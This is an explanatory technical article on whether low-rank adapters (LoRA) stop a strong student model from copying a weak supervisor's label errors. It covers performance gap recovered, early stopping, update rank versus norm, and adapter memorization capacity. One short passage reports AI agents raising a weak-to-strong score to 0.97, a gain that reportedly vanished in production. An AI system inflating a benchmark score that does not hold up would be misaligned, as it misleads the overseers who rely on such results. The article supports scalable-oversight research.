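# Low-rank adapters and whether a limited update keeps a strong model from learning its weak supervisor's errors

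## Weak supervisors, strong students and low-rank adapters

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable machine-learning model, after training on a less capable model's answers, to become better at the task than the model that supplied them. Researchers began studying it because people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method of adjusting a large model by training a small correction and leaving the model's original weights, the numbers set by earlier training, unchanged. A team at Microsoft devised it mostly to save memory, but limiting how training can change a strong model might also keep it from learning the errors in flawed labels.

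### A small model in place of the human

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text to produce a base model, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples of what they want. People usually supply the judgments behind those examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, human raters compare a model's answers, and further training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) worried about the point where raters no longer can, such as when a model writes a million lines of complicated code that no human can reliably check.

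The team, then at OpenAI, had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they replaced the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman model with a much larger one. This kept a gap in ability between supervisor and student.

First they fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. For the language tasks, they train it on half of each dataset and use its predictions on the other half as labels. These labels are probabilities, such as "71% yes". Next they fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those predictions alone. Finally they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on the correct labels. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when trained on correct labels.

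To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. In one of their side experiments, on image classification, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 model that got 56.6% of the test images right. The student was a simple classifier on top of the frozen internal features of DINO ViT-B/8, a stronger vision model that had never trained on category labels. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on the correct ones. The student therefore beat its supervisor by 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 0.415.

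PGR can mislead because it is a ratio. A second student in the same experiment, built on a smaller DINO model, reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR is 0.578. The less accurate student has the higher PGR because the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling was smaller. When the ceiling is barely above the supervisor's score, the ratio means almost nothing. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an AI research group that repeated the setup with openly available models, left four datasets out of its comparisons because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on them.

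The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, all converted to yes/no questions, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size and near zero with the smallest supervisors. In the third task, reward modeling, students predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer and usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Still, the student beat its supervisor in almost every setting, although the training objective did not reward this.

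Researchers still use PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days improving on published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. A group of AI agents then raised the PGR to 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, that gain disappeared in production, which is a reason not to read too much into a high PGR on one pair of models.

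Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways their experiments differ from humans supervising stronger future models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, because they train on so much human writing, but the students in these experiments never practiced predicting small language models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in these experiments than it will be later. The pretraining data also contained many human-level answers to similar tasks, which may make the students' knowledge artificially easy to draw out.

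### Learning the task first and the errors later

The training data don't mark which labels are wrong, so the student's loss, the number that training reduces, is lowest when the student reproduces the supervisor's answers exactly, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning on weak labels should produce a perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Pretraining works against this, because a large pretrained model probably already has a good internal representation of the task and the weak labels only have to bring it out. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the data are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior on the truth.

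Burns and colleagues saw the balance between data and prior shift during training. On the reward modeling task, when supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy on the true labels typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall, well before the student had gone through the training data once. The student was overfitting before it had seen any example twice. Instead of memorizing repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting, it was learning the supervisor's habits, which it carried over to new test questions.

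To measure how much this hurt the student, they compared the student at its best accuracy on the true test labels with the student at the end of training. Stopping at the earlier point raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modeling and by 15 on the language datasets. They call this "cheating" because nobody has the true labels in the situation they care about. A stopping rule based only on agreement with held-out weak labels needs no true labels, but its PGR was 10 points lower than the cheating rule's on the language datasets. They add that picking the best moment from a noisy curve slightly inflates the result.

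A second measurement, how often student and supervisor give the same answer on test questions, supports the same conclusion. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so if they agree more often, the student must be repeating some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that with plain fine-tuning, agreement exceeded the supervisor's accuracy on all three tasks, often noticeably.

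Stopping training early helps if the student learns the true task faster than it learns its supervisor's errors, and later theory describes simple settings where this happens. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes networks simple enough to solve with equations. In these networks, the student learns each component of the true task on its own time scale, and picks up the error caused by the supervisor's limited size on a slower one. The student beats its supervisor if training stops between the two. The right time to stop differs from task to task, and the best times for different components of the same task can conflict. If the supervisor cannot represent part of the task, no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor improvement.

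Other theoretical work partly supports early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that developers should avoid excessive training on weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that, in one regime with abundant data, the student's advantage appears early, while the training loss is still large. But it also finds that early stopping isn't strictly necessary with a finite dataset. Early stopping is therefore one remedy among several, and it is hard to apply because finding the best stopping point requires the correct answers.

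Burns and colleagues concluded that better stopping rules or better regularization (any pressure during training toward simpler or smaller changes) might substantially improve the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups existing explanations of weak-to-strong generalization similarly. Some assume that the student can represent more than the supervisor, others that it trains under heavier or different regularization, and others that training stops early. LoRA belongs with regularization because it restricts the changes that training can make, not the length of training.

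### How LoRA works

A neural network consists largely of matrices, big tables of weights. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its matrix W₀ and passes on the result. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for large language models, keeps W₀ frozen and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is a small number such as 8. With r = 8, A reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers, and B expands those 8 into 4,096 numbers, which the layer adds to its ordinary output. A and B together form the LoRA adapter, which can affect the layer only through those 8 numbers. The adapter's rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix.

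The factor α/r scales the correction. The developer chooses the constant α, and dividing it by the rank r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues didn't tune α, because tuning it with the usual optimizer has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate, the size of each training step.

Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds only zeros. Their product is zero, so W equals W₀ and training starts from the base model. A can't also start at zero, because the gradient for each factor is multiplied by the other factor. If both were zero, neither would ever change.

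At rank 8, A has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries and B has the same number, so the adapter trains 65,536 weights. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, so LoRA trains one weight for every 256 in the matrix, or about 0.4%. In general, the number of trained weights is r times the sum of the matrix's two side lengths, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out with these same dimensions. Doubling the rank doubles this number, which at rank 16 is still less than 1% of the number in the full matrix.

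Hu and colleagues originally developed low-rank adapters to avoid storing a full copy of a 175-billion-weight model for every task, not to deal with wrong labels. Their adapters for GPT-3 cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They hypothesized that so small a correction might be enough because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". They didn't expect this to hold for every task, and suggested that one in a language absent from pretraining could well require training all the weights.

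LoRA is the main example of a restricted update, a fine-tuning method that limits which changes to the base model are possible. Others are bottleneck adapters, which insert small trainable layers between the existing ones; prompt tuning, which trains only extra vectors given to the model alongside the text; and bias-only training, which adjusts only the constants that layers add to their outputs.

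### The anchoring argument

The hope for LoRA under weak supervision is that it keeps the student close to the base model's behavior during training. Others have already proposed parts of this idea. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) report the hypothesis that training fewer weights keeps a model from drifting far from its base. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) contends that a low rank leaves little capacity for fitting arbitrary labels. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA on their students for much the same reason but saw no improvement. The full argument has four premises.

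1. An adapter does not memorize errors that a model can only memorize one by one.
2. The weak supervisor's errors are largely of that kind.
3. What the adapter fails to fit is error rather than truth.
4. The base model's pretrained knowledge survives the training.

A strong student trained on weak labels through an adapter learns the task without the supervisor's mistakes, and ends up closer to the strong ceiling than it would with full fine-tuning.

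Suppose a small model sorts 10,000 emails into spam and not spam and gets 1,500 of them wrong. If the mistakes follow no pattern, each is an idiosyncratic error, and a student can reproduce it only by storing that particular email as an exception. Premise 1 is that the adapter's weights, whether 65,536 per matrix or some other number, won't be used to store 1,500 exceptions. But if the small model mistook every bank notice for spam, the errors are systematic. One simple rule reproduces all 1,500 of them, and the student will apply that rule to next week's bank notices too. Premise 2 is that most of the mistakes are idiosyncratic, and whether that is true depends on the supervisor, not on the adapter's rank.

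Premise 3 concerns the misfit, which is the disagreement that remains between the trained student and the weak labels. Suppose the student disagrees with the small model on 1,500 emails. If those are the 1,500 that the small model got wrong, the student is right on every email. If the small model got them right, the student has added 1,500 mistakes to the ones it copied, and its accuracy is 70%, compared with its supervisor's 85%. The misfit is the same size in both cases, so a developer without the true labels can't tell them apart by measuring it.

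When the student doesn't copy a wrong label, its only other source for a better answer is what it learned in pretraining, such as what a phishing message looks like or how banks write to their customers. Fine-tuning can damage this knowledge. Forgetting usually means the loss of a base model's abilities on tasks other than the one in training, and according to premise 4, the adapter mostly prevents it.

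## Is a rank limit an anchor to the base model?

The anchoring argument assumes that LoRA limits how far training can move the student from the base model. But a fine-tuning method can limit an update in at least four ways:

- it can leave few free weights to train;
- it can let the update act in only a few directions per matrix;
- it can keep the total change small;
- it can make the change slow, so that each training step moves the model only a little.

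A method can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, training just the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix updates only 4,096 weights, half as many as a rank-1 LoRA adapter has, yet the update can have the full rank of 4,096. An update's size depends on how long training runs as well as on its speed, so a slow update can become large and a fast one can stay small.

The rank of a LoRA adapter, which the developer chooses before training, fixes the number of free weights and the number of directions in which the adapter can change each weight matrix. These limits affect how many wrong labels the adapter can memorize, but closeness to the base model also depends on the size of the change. The formula W = W₀ + (α/r)BA doesn't limit that size, because the entries of A and B can keep growing. How large they get depends on the learning rate, α and the length of training.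 *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) tracks the growth by averaging the squared entries of the update, and this average rises from zero during training.

Rank sets only an upper limit on the number of directions an update can use. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA on every matrix, with a high enough rank, is roughly as flexible as full fine-tuning. In practice, adapters tend to use fewer directions than their rank allows. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) measures this with an effective rank, which is 1 when the whole update lies in one direction and approaches the adapter's rank, r, when all r directions carry equal weight. If a rank-8 adapter puts 93% of its strength into one direction and 1% into each of the other seven, its effective rank is about 1.5. In experiments on math problems, instructions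 in Hausa and a mixture of domains, adapters used a smaller share of their available rank as that rank rose.

### One direction is enough to reverse an answer

Take a layer so small that its matrix W₀ is the 2 × 2 identity, which passes two numbers through unchanged. Suppose that when the model reads an email, the first number measures how much the email looks like phishing and the second how much it looks like advertising. Positive means yes and negative means no. Now let u = (1, 0) and let the update be −2uuᵀ, a matrix with −2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere:

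W = W₀ − 2uuᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−2, 0], [0, 0]] = [[−1, 0], [0, 1]]

An email that came out of the old layer as (3, 5) now comes out as (−3, 5). The update has rank one, the lowest rank a change can have, but it reverses the sign of the phishing feature for every email. The model now labels phishing as safe and safe mail as phishing, and every other answer that depends on this feature reverses too. Only answers that depend on the advertising feature stay the same.

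By contrast, adding 0.001 to both diagonal entries is a rank-two update, the highest rank possible here, and it turns (3, 5) into (3.003, 5.005). No sign changes for any email, so no answer changes. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is the usual measure of the matrix's overall size. It is 2 for the rank-one update and about 0.0014 for the rank-two update.

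A LoRA adapter can easily make the rank-one change. Suppose A has settled at (1, 0). With α/r at 1, the first entry of B has to go from zero to −2. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step while the gradient keeps pointing the same way, so at a learning rate of 0.0005, B gets there in about 4,000 steps. If α/r is 2, B needs to reach only −1, which takes about 2,000 steps, and a tenfold higher learning rate cuts that to about 200, all with the rank still at one.

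LoRA tends to start slowly. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester explain in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) that the zeros in B and the small random numbers in A keep both gradients small at first. In their experiments on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, LoRA did poorly on math and coding at low learning rates, and higher rates helped until training became unstable. So the slowness depends on the training settings, and developers have a reason to choose settings that reduce it.

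Wang and colleagues also separate an update's rank from its norm, which measures how strongly the update acts. They estimate how much an update ΔW changes the loss on the model's old training data by averaging, over the old examples,

(∂ℓ/∂y) · ΔWx

where x is the layer's input and ∂ℓ/∂y is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output. The old examples fix both of these, so what fine-tuning controls is ΔW. If ΔW grows tenfold, so does the estimate, whatever the rank. The estimate holds only for small updates, but it explains why the team adds a cap on the update's singular values, the numbers that measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its directions. Vision models trained with the cap learned about as well as with ordinary LoRA and forgot less. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) likewise attributes forgetting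 to the growth of an adapter's singular values during training, and clips them at a bound taken from the pretrained matrix.

### Anchors that pull the student back

Developers have more direct ways than a rank limit to keep a student near its base model. They can add a penalty to the loss that grows as the student's output probabilities diverge from the base model's on the same text. They can also penalize changes to the weights by adding λ‖W − W₀‖², where λ is a constant and ‖W − W₀‖² is the sum of the squared weight changes. Or they can average the student's weights with the base model's, either once after training or repeatedly during it.

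The two penalties act at every training step. For the reversed phishing feature, the update is −s·uuᵀ, where s is its size. The distance penalty is then λs², and its pull back toward the base model is 2λs, which doubles when s doubles. A rank limit exerts no such pull, because the update has rank 1 whether s is 0.001 or 2,000. A penalty on outputs would be large for the reversal and close to zero for the harmless full-rank change, because it compares answers rather than weights.

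Averaging the student's weights with the base model's after training can undo the damage. A mixture of three quarters base model and one quarter student shrinks the change of −2 to −0.5, so the phishing feature returns to its original sign at half its original strength. With LoRA, multiplying α by a quarter has the same effect, because the frozen weights are the same in both models.

Weight decay on the adapter matrices A and B acts as a weak anchor to the base model, because it pulls them toward zero, and an adapter at zero leaves the base model unchanged. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) recasts this form of LoRA training as minimizing the loss plus λ times the sum of the update's singular values, subject to a rank of at most r. The pull comes entirely from the λ term, so when λ is zero, only the rank limit remains.

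### Adding a penalty to LoRA

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that a rank limit alone did not keep a model from forgetting, which left room for an extra penalty to help. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, with rank-16 adapters on GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Because the actual pretraining data isn't public, they measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of commonsense and science knowledge. Plain LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but its score on these tests still fell substantially during training.

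Their method, LaLoRA, penalizes each adapter weight for moving away from its starting value. Before training, they run one small batch from each of the three tests through the model and record how sensitive the loss is to each adapter weight. Weights that strongly affect the loss get a heavy penalty, and the rest can move almost freely. For comparison, they also tried a distance penalty that treats all adapter weights alike. The scores are averages over three runs.

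| Training method | Commonsense accuracy (retention) | Math accuracy (learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LoRA with the weighted penalty | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LoRA with a strong plain penalty | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LoRA with a weak plain penalty | 63.3% | 24.8% |

The weighted penalty kept 4.0 points of commonsense accuracy that plain LoRA lost, and it lowered the math score by 0.8 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. A weighted penalty 100 times stronger kept 4.9 points and left the math score practically unchanged. The strong plain penalty kept 4.8 points but lowered the math score by 6.4 points, about a quarter of the model's score.

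The case for weighting is less clear on MATH, a harder set of problems. A strong plain penalty kept 6.9 points and lost 0.2, while the strongest weighted penalty kept 7.1 and lost 1.2. However, plain LoRA solved only 7.8% of these problems, so there was little learning for either penalty to reduce.

One worry is that Sliwa and colleagues estimated the importance of the weights on the same three tests that they used to measure forgetting. But when they estimated it on only one test at a time, the penalty still reduced forgetting on all three. The experiment can't show whether a penalty protects a student from wrong labels, because the math solutions in the training data were of high quality.

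### Drift grows with size and depth

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, looked for the point at which an adapter starts to disturb the base model. They study a simplified transformer in which every layer has the same attention matrices. Tokens behave like particles that move a little at each layer and eventually gather into clusters. The researchers use a change in these clusters, caused by the adapter, as a proxy for forgetting.

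In one version of the theory, each layer gets its own random adapter. In a model with L layers, each layer contributes 1/L of its push. Because the pushes are independent, they partly cancel, and L pushes of strength η add up to about η/√L. While η is far below √L, the tokens stay close to where the base model would have put them. Once η is comparable to √L, a lasting shift appears, and its size depends on the sum of the squared strengths of the adapter's directions. That sum is 16 for both a rank-16 adapter with sixteen directions of strength 1 and a rank-1 adapter with a single direction of strength 4, so the theory predicts the same shift for both.

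The researchers then added random matrices to a real model, Qwen 3 0.6B, at five ranks from 4 to 256. The model's loss on ordinary text rose once the matrix's Frobenius norm passed a certain value, and at equal norm the rank made no difference. For trained adapters, the norm was still a crucial factor, but rank also mattered, an effect the simplified model mostly doesn't capture.

Koubbi and colleagues suspect that this is because the directions an adapter learns are not random. The trained adapters overlapped more with the strongest direction of the pretrained matrices than random ones would, and at ranks 8 and 32 the overlap grew during training. A low rank therefore doesn't keep an adapter away from the features the base model relies on most.

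*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also finds that adapters of rank 1 to 32 forget almost equally when different tasks use nearly perpendicular directions. Its explanation is that the gradients keep an effective rank near 1 at every nominal rank, which was observed but not proved. On real benchmarks, however, forgetting varied with rank by 10 to 19%.

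Depth matters because a small disturbance can build up from layer to layer. Koubbi and colleagues illustrate this with 20 tokens in two dimensions, again using the identity matrix. They subtract 0.01 from one diagonal entry, a rank-one change 200 times smaller than the phishing reversal. They prove that under a change like this, the tokens follow the base model for a while and then, in a deep enough network, break away from its clusters. So an update that doesn't change any answers in a single layer may still change some after many layers.

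They saw a similar pattern in the trained Qwen adapters. They looked for the first layer where the adapted model's internal state differed from the base model's by more than 20%. This was around layer 28 early in training and around layer 16 by the end, although each adapter's rank stayed the same. The theory behind these experiments is a rough guide at best, since the team found that very few attention layers in Llama 2 meet its assumptions, but the Qwen measurements don't depend on them.

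### The weak sense in which LoRA is an anchor

LoRA's rank limit preserves some of each adapted layer's original behavior even after training. With a rank-8 adapter on a layer with 4,096 inputs, there is a subspace of at least 4,088 dimensions in which A maps every input to zero, so the layer's output is unchanged. But training determines which directions A responds to, and almost any real input will have some component along them.

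LoRA is an anchor only in a weak sense. It starts the student at the base model and confines the change in each matrix to at most r directions, but it does not limit how far the student can move in those directions. The student stays close to the base model only if the learning rate, α and training time keep that movement small.

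## Does an adapter have room to memorize wrong labels?

Premise 1 of the anchoring argument is that an adapter does not memorize isolated errors. If that is true, something other than limited capacity probably explains it. An adapter trains few weights, but one of ordinary size still has far more room than the errors in a weakly labeled dataset are likely to need.

### Counting free choices

In *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, Brady Steele proves a limit on memorization capacity, the number of arbitrary labels an update can fit. The proof compares the adapter's free choices with the requirements the labels impose. The adapter has rank r and updates a matrix with d rows and k columns.

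1. Training can set the r(d + k) entries of A and B.
2. Some of these choices make no difference. At rank 1, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product BA unchanged. At higher ranks, BM and M⁻¹A give the same product as B and A for any invertible r × r matrix M. M has r² entries, so r² of the choices are redundant.
3. That leaves r(d + k) − r² = r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom.
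4. Each training example imposes at least one requirement on the layer's output, and if the labels follow no pattern, the requirements are independent.
5. With more than r(d + k − r) examples, there are more requirements than free choices, so at least one labeling is impossible for every rank-r update.

A rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has at most 8 × 8,184 = 65,472 degrees of freedom, 64 fewer than its 65,536 trained weights.

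A rank-1 update to a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 × (2 + 2 − 1) = 3 degrees of freedom. Suppose two emails enter the layer as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the training data require the first output to change by (1, 0) and the second by (0, 1). These requirements set four numbers, one more than a rank-1 update has degrees of freedom. Only the identity matrix meets them, and it has rank two. A rank-1 update changes both outputs along the same line, so it can meet either requirement but not both.

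The theorem covers one matrix, but developers usually put adapters on dozens, and the later layers transform whatever the earlier ones change. Steele also stresses that the bound guarantees only that some labeling can't be fit. A particular dataset's wrong labels may be easy to fit even above the limit, or impossible to fit below it. In Steele's experiments, rank-2 and rank-4 adapters fell short of full training accuracy on noisy labels while ranks 32 and 64 came close, but that doesn't show that the adapters had reached the theorem's limit.

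The theorem's biggest mismatch with weak supervision is that its count suits exact outputs better than yes/no labels. Requiring an output to equal 3 uses up a degree of freedom, but requiring it to be above zero may not, because many settings of the weights already satisfy that condition. Steele therefore treats the bound for classification as a rough guide.

### Rules need fewer directions than exceptions

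A capacity limit would be most useful if it left enough room to learn the true task but too little to learn the errors. Whether such a limit exists depends on how much room each needs. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) developed a way to measure this in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. A task's intrinsic dimension is roughly the smallest number of free directions training needs to solve it.

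Their introductory example has 1,000 weights. The first 100 must sum to 1, the next 100 to 2, and so on through ten groups. From any solution, the weights can move in 990 independent directions and still meet all ten requirements, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) bases a formal definition on the same subtraction, the number of weights minus the dimension of the set of solutions.

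Nobody can do this subtraction directly for a real neural network, so Li and colleagues restrict the training instead:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ holds the network's D starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z holds the d numbers that training may change. The team raises d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of one trained normally. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights needed a d of about 750. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the required d differed by a factor of only 1.33. The extra weights in a larger network mostly add ways to reach the same solution.

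Adding arbitrary exceptions to the introductory example raises its intrinsic dimension. If ten particular weights in each group must also equal randomly chosen values, each of these 100 requirements removes one direction from the set of solutions, and the intrinsic dimension rises from 10 to 110. Shuffling a dataset's labels has a similar effect, because no rule then connects one label to the next. The intrinsic dimension of a true task can stay in the hundreds as the number of examples grows, but with shuffled labels it grows with the dataset.

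This is the best theoretical support for the capacity half of premise 1. In principle, a limit could leave enough room to learn the rule but not its exceptions as well. On this simple count, though, 2,000 random errors add at most around 2,000 directions, while a single rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,472. When Li and colleagues required a network to match a very well-tuned baseline instead of reaching 90% of it, the measured dimension could rise almost to the total number of weights. A limit tight enough to exclude the exceptions may therefore also keep the model from gaining the last few points of real accuracy.

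### How much room 2,000 errors take

One weight can store more than one yes/no label. Suppose a model has a single weight w and answers yes when sin(2πwx) is positive and no when it is negative. At w = 0.4, its answers for x = 1, 2, 4 and 8 are yes, no, no, yes. At w = 0.3, they are yes, no, yes, yes. The answers match the binary digits of w, with 0 for yes and 1 for no, so a weight with enough digits can store practically any list of labels. No useful network works quite like this, but deep networks are also nonlinear, so their number of weights doesn't strictly limit how many labels they can fit. Capacity is better measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

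Consider a student the size of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and developers often put adapters on two of its matrices, the query and value matrices. At rank 8, the count per layer is:

- query matrix: 65,536 weights, as for any 4,096 × 4,096 matrix;
- value matrix: 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 weights.

The adapters have about 3.4 million weights across 32 layers. At 2 bits per weight, a common estimate for neural networks, they can hold about 6.8 million bits.

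Suppose the supervisor labels 20,000 yes/no questions and gets a random 2,000 of them wrong. A student that already knows the right answers only needs to store which 2,000 to flip. The number of bits this takes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists:

20,000 × [0.1 × log₂(10) + 0.9 × log₂(10/9)] ≈ 9,400

That is 4.7 bits per error, and the full list contains about as much information as 280 random ten-digit phone numbers. The adapters have room for more than 700 copies of the list, and even at rank 1 they would have room for about 90.

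The conclusion holds under less favorable assumptions. If the student knew none of the answers and had to store all 20,000 labels separately, it would need 20,000 bits. If it also had to reproduce the supervisor's probabilities to the nearest percent, it would need about 133,000 bits, or 2% of the total. This count leaves out the capacity needed to tell questions apart. The frozen model probably makes most of these distinctions already, since different texts produce different internal states, but opposite labels for two nearly identical questions would be harder to store.

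### Measuring an adapter's capacity in bits

The 2-bit estimate comes from networks in which all the weights were trained. An adapter's weights might store less, because they can act only through a frozen network. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters to memorize random sequences of tokens (word fragments). Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, a model that hasn't stored a sequence needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model can encode it in 200 bits, training must have stored the other 504.

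The team increased the number of sequences until the total amount stored stopped rising, then divided that total by the number of trained weights. Most of the long runs used a small model with 2.2 million weights. The MLP layers in the table are the parts of the model that process each token separately.

| What training could change | Trained weights | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
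| Rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, MLP matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank 8, attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Adapters stored somewhat less per weight than full fine-tuning did. Storage grew slightly faster than the number of weights, so doubling the rank multiplied the total by about 2.2. On the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 weights stored 98% of 800 sequences, 93% of 1,600 and 54% of 3,200. The 54% equals 2.22 bits per weight and was still rising when training ended.

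The Llama example puts its adapters on attention matrices, where they may store less than they would on MLP matrices. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-3 attention adapter stored only 0.53 bits per weight, while an MLP adapter of about the same size stored 2.27. One likely cause is that an attention adapter affects a token's prediction through averages over earlier tokens, whereas an MLP adapter changes the internal state at that token directly. With a learning rate three times higher, the attention adapter stored nothing. At 0.53 bits per weight, the adapters in the Llama example would hold about 1.8 million bits, still about 190 times what the 2,000 errors need. The supervisor would have to label roughly 3.9 million questions, with a tenth of them wrong at random, to fill that capacity.

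Pretraining seems to reduce an adapter's room for arbitrary information only slightly. Tan and colleagues put the same rank-16 adapter on a pretrained model and on one whose frozen weights were random. At first, the adapter on the random model stored only 0.71 bits per weight, against 2.80 on the pretrained model, mostly because the random model's outputs were too weak to express a confident prediction. When training could also adjust a single number that scales the outputs, the random model reached 3.23 bits and the pretrained one 2.96. The pretrained model may have stored slightly less because training first had to overcome its confident predictions. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, initially needed 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit sequence. A confident student also has to overcome its own predictions before it can repeat a wrong label, but this takes up little of the adapter's capacity.

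These are lower bounds for the models Tan and colleagues tested, the largest of which had 1.5 billion weights. Training on random tokens for a very long time shows how much an adapter can store when storage is the only goal. Ordinary fine-tuning has a different goal and uses far fewer steps.

### When adapters run out of room

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines looked for capacity limits in more ordinary training. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on collections of instructions and reasoning problems, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in each setting. High-rank adapters learned almost exactly as full fine-tuning did. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve for a while, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank. The researchers attribute this to the adapters running out of capacity. The adapters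 keep learning after that point, but each further step improves them less.

"LoRA Without Regret" found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the adapters cover all layers, especially the MLP layers, and the dataset doesn't contain more information than the adapters can hold. Attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only adapters even with slightly more weights (about 250 million versus about 240 million).

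The second condition is easy to meet with yes/no labels. Thinking Machines estimates that language-model training data usually carry about 1 bit per token. A yes/no label carries at most 1 bit, so the 20,000 labels in the example contain no more information than about 20,000 tokens of ordinary text. Thinking Machines makes a similar calculation for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a reward for each attempt. Training on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts each gives about 320,000 bits if each reward carries 1 bit, while a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights. In its reinforcement learning experiments, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

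This is a problem for the anchoring argument. When an adapter learns as well as full fine-tuning, it also has more capacity than it needs, so limited capacity can't be what makes it reject bad labels. A developer could lower the rank until capacity ran short, but the adapter would then also learn the true task less efficiently.

Adapters do run into smaller limits when they have to store facts exactly. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on two 8-billion-weight models to recall a fictional phone book and to accept false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". The second task is close to learning a wrong label, since the model has already learned the correct fact. The adapters had ranks from 2 to 1,024 and were trained on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of facts. Higher-rank adapters stored more. At any given rank, recall got worse as the number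 of facts grew, and it did so sooner at low ranks.

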